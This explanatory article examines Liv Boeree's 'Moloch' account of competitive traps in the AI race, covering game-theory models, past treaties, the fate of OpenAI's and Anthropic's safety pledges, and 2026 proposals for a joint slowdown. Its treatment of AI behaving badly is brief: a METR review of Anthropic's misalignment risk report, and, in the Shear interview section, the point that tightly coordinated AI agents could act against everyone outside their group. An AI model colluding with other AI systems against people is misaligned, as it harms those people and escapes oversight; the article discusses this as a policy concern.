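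If LeCun and Ng are right that powerful AI will be easy to control, Boeree's condition implies that more competition is welcome. So their main disagreement with her is about the technology, and game theory can't settle it. Ng's comparison with Mars is weaker now because it assumed that powerful AI was far off. LeCun's comparison with aircraft works only if early failures are small enough to learn from and companies take the time to learn from them. Boeree doubts that companies will take that time when they are competing.

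Ng's suspicion of regulation is harder to dismiss. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics raised a similar concern in 2026, when leaders of several AI companies backed a slowdown. But those companies could benefit from new rules even if the danger is real.

Katja Grace, the founder of the research group AI Impacts, takes the danger seriously but questions whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In a 2023 article for Time, she compared it to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may break the ice and drown along with everyone else, so walking can be the best choice even if others run. In an ordinary arms race, a country that keeps building weapons is safer than one that stops alone, but a company that wins the AI race gains nothing if it loses control of its AI.

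Fudenberg and Koh's model helps show when Grace is right. In it, two firms care only about profit, and each can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low enough, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can hold back without a government forcing them to. In between, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, much as Boeree's concertgoers would stay seated if they trusted the people in front to do the same.

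Suppose two such firms are evenly matched, and their profits grow by 20% a year when both race but by only 10% when both slow down to match safety research, which advances at half their top speed. Under the model's formulas, both would be better off racing unless the risk of disaster was equivalent to at least 10% a year. At 8%, the race wouldn't be a trap for them, since they would prefer it to a joint slowdown. But everyone else would share the danger without sharing the profits. The problem would then be an externality, and the firms might oppose a rule that made both slow down.

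In the model, both firms also agree about the danger, but real companies may not. A chief executive who shares LeCun's view has every reason to race. A rival who shares Grace's view then has to decide whether slowing down alone would help. If the first firm will cross the ice regardless, the second may run too, believing it can do so more carefully. This is Boeree's second step again, and it can happen even if nobody wants a disaster or thinks winning would be safe, as long as the worried company thinks its own victory would be less dangerous than its rival's.

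### AI in industries that already cause harm

Boeree's other argument about AI would apply even if a single company built all of it. AI can help almost anyone achieve almost any goal, so she expects it to speed up industries whose profits already conflict with the public good. On Hear This Idea, she gave the example of AI making alcohol marketing more effective, and the more extreme example of it helping dealers sell methamphetamine. She also worried that faster economic growth would increase fossil fuel use, although she acknowledged that AI might help produce more clean energy.

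Boeree developed this argument in her March 2023 conversation with Schmachtenberger. According to the summary *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*, the conversation presents global capitalism as an already misaligned superintelligence. It turns labour, ideas and natural resources into capital, much as an AI whose only goal is making paper clips turns the world into them in a famous thought experiment. AI would make this system more efficient by improving every other technology, so the damage could come before AGI. Schmachtenberger returned to this theme in organism.earth's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), a conversation with Nate Hagens.

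This is a different problem from the race between AI companies, and slowing that race would only delay it. If alcohol companies profit from addiction, changing the rules for selling alcohol is a more direct remedy. AI will also speed up useful industries, so the overall effect depends on which industries gain most, and Boeree doesn't try to estimate that.

The comparison between corporations and superintelligent AI has critics too. In a comment on *Dan Luu on You Can Only Communicate One Top Priority*, a LessWrong forum discussion, the pseudonymous writer Gwern called corporations "extremely stupid, much stupider than the sum of their parts". Gwern argued that they become less efficient as they grow and can't copy themselves reliably, so well-run firms don't displace the rest the way fitter COVID variants did. The show notes for Boeree's *Hear This Idea* interview quote this comment alongside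 a study of more than 23,000 companies, in which profit per employee fell as companies grew. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* makes the narrower point that corporations are superhuman only at tasks they can divide among large numbers of people.

Fin Moorhouse raised a similar objection, asking Boeree why companies haven't already caused ruin if they resemble dangerous AI. She replied that regulation and legal liability may have prevented worse, and that the economy is still using up oil and rare minerals at prices that don't reflect their scarcity. She agreed that companies become less efficient as they grow, but thought this was largely because of human limitations, such as taking about 20 years to become productive and caring about status. She said a system of many AI agents might not have these problems, and she would expect its abilities to grow faster than the number of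 agents.

She gave no evidence for that last prediction, and said she was no expert on company structure and had never run a team of more than three people. AI agents may also have their own coordination problems. But her answer addresses part of Gwern's objection. If harmful companies have been tolerable partly because they are slow and badly coordinated, they could do more damage once AI makes them efficient.

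Another part of Gwern's comment supports her argument about the race. Gwern thinks a corporation can have only one top priority at a time. Others in the discussion replied that it can still have secondary priorities, but if a company's top priority were to release its next model before a rival does, safety would have to be a secondary one.

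## Her ways out, from treaties to company leaders and the Win-Win podcast

Boeree sees two ways out of a Moloch trap. One is to change the rules so that the harmful move no longer gives an advantage. The other is to persuade the players to accept a small loss now for everyone's later benefit. On Clearer Thinking, she said that both seemed "equally impossible" for a problem as big as clickbait, and that most large traps probably need some of each.

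The filter example roughly shows what each route requires. When filters worked well, an influencer gained 1 unit by using one, whatever her rival did, and her rival lost 3. A rule against filters would work if the expected penalty exceeded 1 unit, so with a 10% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed 10. Persuasion would work if each influencer cared about her rival's losses more than a third as much as her own, which is a modest requirement. But if only one of them were persuaded, she would end up with 2 units and her rival with 6, so she would be the first to go in a business where the losers drop out.

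Spencer Greenberg asked whether grassroots persuasion had ever ended a trap. Boeree suggested the moral rejection of slavery and concern for animals, where she thinks social norms changed before the law did. Greenberg pointed out that Americans were forced to give up slavery. Britain also ended slavery in most of its empire through an 1833 act of Parliament, and paid the owners £20 million. Persuasion was essential in both countries, but it worked largely by building support for a new rule.

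Her better example is small groups such as early human tribes, which punished members who took more than their share. She calls gossip "a very powerful anti-Moloch tool" because it exposed those members. These social defences depend on people knowing one another and meeting again. She said on Hear This Idea that they were enough until technology allowed one selfish person to do far more damage.

### Why earlier agreements held

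Boeree's main evidence that countries can escape these traps is three international agreements. In each case, cooperation was easier than she suggests.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and aerosols that were destroying the ozone layer. Boeree argues that this should have been too hard, because CFCs were cheap and worked well. But a small number of chemical companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, backed international limits in 1986 and was well placed to sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions made the remaining countries better off joining once enough others had joined.

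The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Air samples pointed to eastern China as a major source, and emissions soon fell again. Boeree calls ozone depletion by and large a problem of the past. That is fair for CFC production, but the ozone layer is still recovering. A United Nations-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the layer over Antarctica would recover only around 2066.

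Her second example is the fall in nuclear weapons from 60,000 to 12,000 or 13,000, depending on the interview. The peak, in the mid-1980s, was probably closer to 70,000. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 warheads in January 2025, with 9,614 in military stockpiles and the rest retired and awaiting dismantlement. The United States and Russia made most of the cuts as the Cold War ended, when each had far more warheads than it needed for deterrence. They could check many of the treaty limits by satellite and by inspecting each other's bases.

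Some of this happened without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later. This is good evidence for Boeree's second route because one leader acted first and his rival followed, although the end of the Cold War had made acting first much less risky.

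Boeree acknowledged in 2023 that the nuclear treaties were starting to fray, and they have weakened further since. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. An agreement between two rivals is also harder to maintain once a third is catching up with them. The Stockholm institute estimated that China had at least 600 warheads by January 2025 and was adding about 100 a year.

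She also praises Argentina for choosing not to build nuclear weapons, which she describes as stepping out of the game at some risk to itself. But Brazil, its main rival, stepped out too, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

The third agreement, the Antarctic Treaty, dates from 1959. Its twelve original members agreed to use the continent only for peaceful purposes, put their territorial claims on hold and gave one another the right to inspect any base. They gave up little, because nobody had a cheap way to extract Antarctica's resources. A ban on mining came only with a separate agreement in 1991.

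AI shares some of the conditions that helped, but not the most important one.

| | CFCs | Nuclear cuts | Antarctica | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of restraint | Low once substitutes existed | Low, given the surplus | Low | High for a company acting alone |
| Main players | A few large producers | Two governments | Twelve governments | A few companies, mostly in the US and China |
| Detecting cheats | Air samples | Satellites and inspections | Inspections | Easier for data centres than for software |

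The small number of leading companies is encouraging, and so is their dependence on specialised chips, which inspectors could count. The notes to another episode of Clearer Thinking mention chip tracking, limits on training runs and inspections as possible parts of a deal between the US and China. But satellite images can't show that a company has cut its safety tests from months to days. Inspectors also learn less from counting chips as algorithms improve. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent progress.

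Boeree hopes that cryptography can supply some of the missing trust. She is excited by zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenberg mentioned a proposal to use related methods in disarmament, so a country could show inspectors a real warhead without revealing its design. An AI company might similarly prove that it had kept to a limit without handing over its model. Greenberg's other example was Kickstarter, where backers pay only if enough others pledge. The equivalent for AI would be a pledge to slow down that takes effect only once every major rival has made it, so no company would risk slowing down alone.

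The largest difference is how much a company loses by holding back. Refrigerator makers could switch gases and go on selling refrigerators, but a company that delays its best model has nothing as good to sell in the meantime. On this evidence, the treaties show that governments can cooperate when holding back requires little sacrifice and cheating is visible, but they are weaker evidence that rivals will give up something they badly want.

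### The appeal to company leaders

In her TED talk, Boeree said that smart regulation might help with AI but that the competitors themselves have the most influence over the race. She asked the heads of AI companies to admit the risks of what they are building and to put the common good ahead of their own advantage. They could still compete, but in what she calls a race to the top, over who has the best security criteria or devotes the most resources to alignment research.

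She was more favourable to regulation on Hear This Idea, where she called it the best mechanism so far for limiting the harm done by misaligned industries. Her examples were rules that make casinos check for addiction and penalties for polluters. Fin Moorhouse added legal liability as another mechanism. A restaurant has a clear reason not to poison its customers, who can sue, but it was unclear who would be liable when one company leases an AI model to another.

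When Boeree posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for feedback, a researcher who works on AI alignment and game theory approved of nearly all of it but questioned the appeal to leaders. Boeree had implied that the key thing was whether leaders were willing to stop playing Moloch's game. The researcher thought willingness alone might achieve nothing, because a leader who tried to stop could be fired. The researcher thought it mattered more how free leaders are to hold back and what they would lose by doing so, and would therefore work on making it possible for companies to compete on safety instead of just telling them that they should.

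This objection seems right, and it fits Boeree's theory better than her appeal does. Her podcast's slogan is "Don't hate the players, change the game!", yet the talk relies heavily on the players. If payoffs drive the race, one generous chief executive changes little unless others follow.

A month after the talk, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The board didn't give safety as its reason, so this isn't a direct test of the researcher's point, but it suggests that staff and investors can overrule the people nominally in charge of an AI company.

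A cautious chief executive risks more than being fired. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint a majority of the board, which should give a cautious chief executive some protection from impatient investors. But Anthropic still abandoned its promise to pause, and it blamed its rivals.

### What became of the 2023 pledges

Boeree gave the companies credit for their early promises but didn't treat them as proof that her remedy was working. Topol recalled in their interview that she had praised OpenAI for putting 20% of its resources towards alignment, and had also praised Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but had called the promises just words so far.

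OpenAI's pledge was narrower than that summary suggests. In July 2023 it promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Since AI companies were buying computing power quickly, this would have been a shrinking share of the total even if OpenAI had kept its promise. By May 2024 both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing several people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never given it the promised computing power.

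OpenAI still does alignment research, and moving it into other teams isn't necessarily a retreat. The company's handling of the computing power it promised is harder to defend. That was the only measurable part of the pledge, and outsiders could neither check whether OpenAI was delivering it nor penalise the company if it didn't.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has lasted longer, but it no longer includes the promise to pause that made it a good example of Boeree's race to the top. In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined one of the company's risk reports in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. It judged the report "far from adequate for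 confidently ruling out misalignment".

Such scrutiny is useful, and a company with no published policy would have escaped it, but it is much less than Boeree asked for. Anthropic accepted some embarrassment, which is less damaging than falling behind. Both pledges were weakened when keeping them would have required the most sacrifice, much as one would expect from the forum researcher's argument.

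### The 2026 proposals to slow down together

In 2026 people inside AI companies began asking for rules that would bind all the companies. In July more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. These requests are relevant to Boeree's remedy, though nothing suggests that her talk prompted them.

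Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September and set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading labs would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A lab with a much stronger new model might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

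Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the September call. So these competitors say they would welcome a rule that bound them all, which is what we should expect if they are really caught in a trap. But a company can easily support a slowdown in public while fighting every clause of the bill.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the big companies would be writing rules to suit themselves. This charge fits the plan's assessments and outside testing better than its waiting period. A rich company can afford assessments and testing more easily than a newcomer can, although the plan is aimed at frontier labs, not small start-ups. The waiting period would mostly hold back whoever was ahead and give rivals time to catch up, so leading companies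 that wanted only to protect their position would have little reason to ask for it. A US law wouldn't bind developers in China, which is presumably why the employees asked for an international effort.

OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want labs to agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

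Kaplan replied four days later. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. Boeree has the same worry about likes on social media. A treaty on AI needs something inspectors can measure, and companies under pressure will look for ways to improve their AI without changing the measured value.

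These were still proposals in early December. They are closer to Boeree's first route than to the sacrifice she asked of leaders in 2023, because nobody has to go first. But willing leaders had to propose them, so her two routes may be harder to separate than she suggests. A chief executive who would lose ground by slowing down alone can still lobby for a rule that removes that disadvantage.

### Win-Win

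Boeree's other answer to Moloch is a character called Win-Win, the god of healthy competition. She told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that she wondered who this god would be after spending so long dressed as the god of lose-lose games, and "couldn't get beyond the name Win-Win". Win-Win is a little mischievous, enjoys a contest, and knows when to compete and when to cooperate. When Greenberg said Win-Win reminded him of the Burning Man festival, she replied that Burning Man is what happens when Win-Win goes to a party.

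She connects the character with *Finite and Infinite Games*, a short book by James Carse that distinguishes finite games, played to beat the other players, from infinite games, played to keep playing. If enough people adopted the second attitude, she said, humanity might grow out of its Moloch problem. She called Win-Win her "hand-wavy solution". The idea has some value as a mindset rather than a mechanism, since people who want to cooperate still have to recognise when a contest has gone wrong. It doesn't explain what a cooperative player should do when a ruthless one is winning, beyond her assurance that Win-Win is strong enough to slap Moloch down.

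Win-Win, the podcast named after the character, is more practical. It consists mainly of interviews, often an hour and a half or longer, about how competition works in the guest's field and how a win-lose system might become one where everybody gains. Recent guests include the philosopher Will MacAskill, the British politician Katie Lam and Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute. Rutt's movement, Game B, aims to replace an economy driven by financial returns with self-governing communities that cooperate.

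In September 2025, Win-Win released a conversation with Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive during Altman's five-day absence. Shear argues that trying to control AI by giving it fixed values will fail. His company, Softmax, studies what he calls organic alignment, in which AI agents learn to act as part of a larger group, much as cells form a body. It experiments with small agents in virtual worlds. If organic alignment worked, it would be a direct answer to Moloch, because the agents would care about the group from the start. The conversation also covered the problem that agents aligned with one another are not necessarily aligned with people. A well-coordinated group of AI systems could be worse for everyone outside it than a disorganised one.

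In January 2026, Boeree and her occasional co-host, Igor Kurganov, debated AI risk for nearly two hours with the economist Tyler Cowen, who disagreed with much of the usual case for worrying about AI. He thinks inflexible human institutions may be a bigger danger than a rogue superintelligence, and that society's slowness to adopt AI matters more than the technology's raw ability. He also thinks people who discuss AI risk give too little weight to market evidence about it. If Cowen is right, the race between the labs matters less than Boeree fears, because even a reckless winner would have to wait for society to adopt its AI.

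The episode closest to her own theory came out on 1 April 2026. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher turned whistleblower, discussed whether governments or markets should control AI. They used a format called the anti-debate, devised by the producer Stephanie Lepp. It begins with opening statements and rebuttals, like an ordinary debate, followed by a stage for steelmanning, which means putting the other side's case as strongly as possible, and a stage for looking for weaknesses. In the longest stage, about 26 of the 85 minutes, the two men searched for a position that would satisfy them both. The format applies her first route on a small scale by giving the speakers a goal other than winning.

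Boeree has also been paid by one of the companies in the AI race she criticises. In February 2026 she interviewed John Schultz, a Google DeepMind engineer, about a project in which language models played 900,000 hands of poker. The interview was her channel's first paid partnership, with Google DeepMind and its partner Kaggle. She told her audience that the views were her own but that "there are also direct financial incentives behind this particular interview". The disclosure was clear, and a poker champion is a natural choice for the subject, but listeners may reasonably bear the payment in mind when she discusses the company.

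Boeree's recent material on AI policy is mostly about the dangers of uncontrolled AI and of government overreach. The notes to the Shear episode describe the labs as far from proving that they can safely control superintelligent AI. In March 2026 she talked to the free-speech advocate Greg Lukianoff about the opposite danger, that AI makes large-scale censorship and surveillance possible, while its potential to spread hazardous information gives governments a reason to use them. In her notes to the Lam interview, she complains of overregulation in Britain and the "creeping loss of adult agency". So she supports regulating AI without being enthusiastic about regulation in general, and she seems as wary of a state that controls AI as of companies that race to build it.
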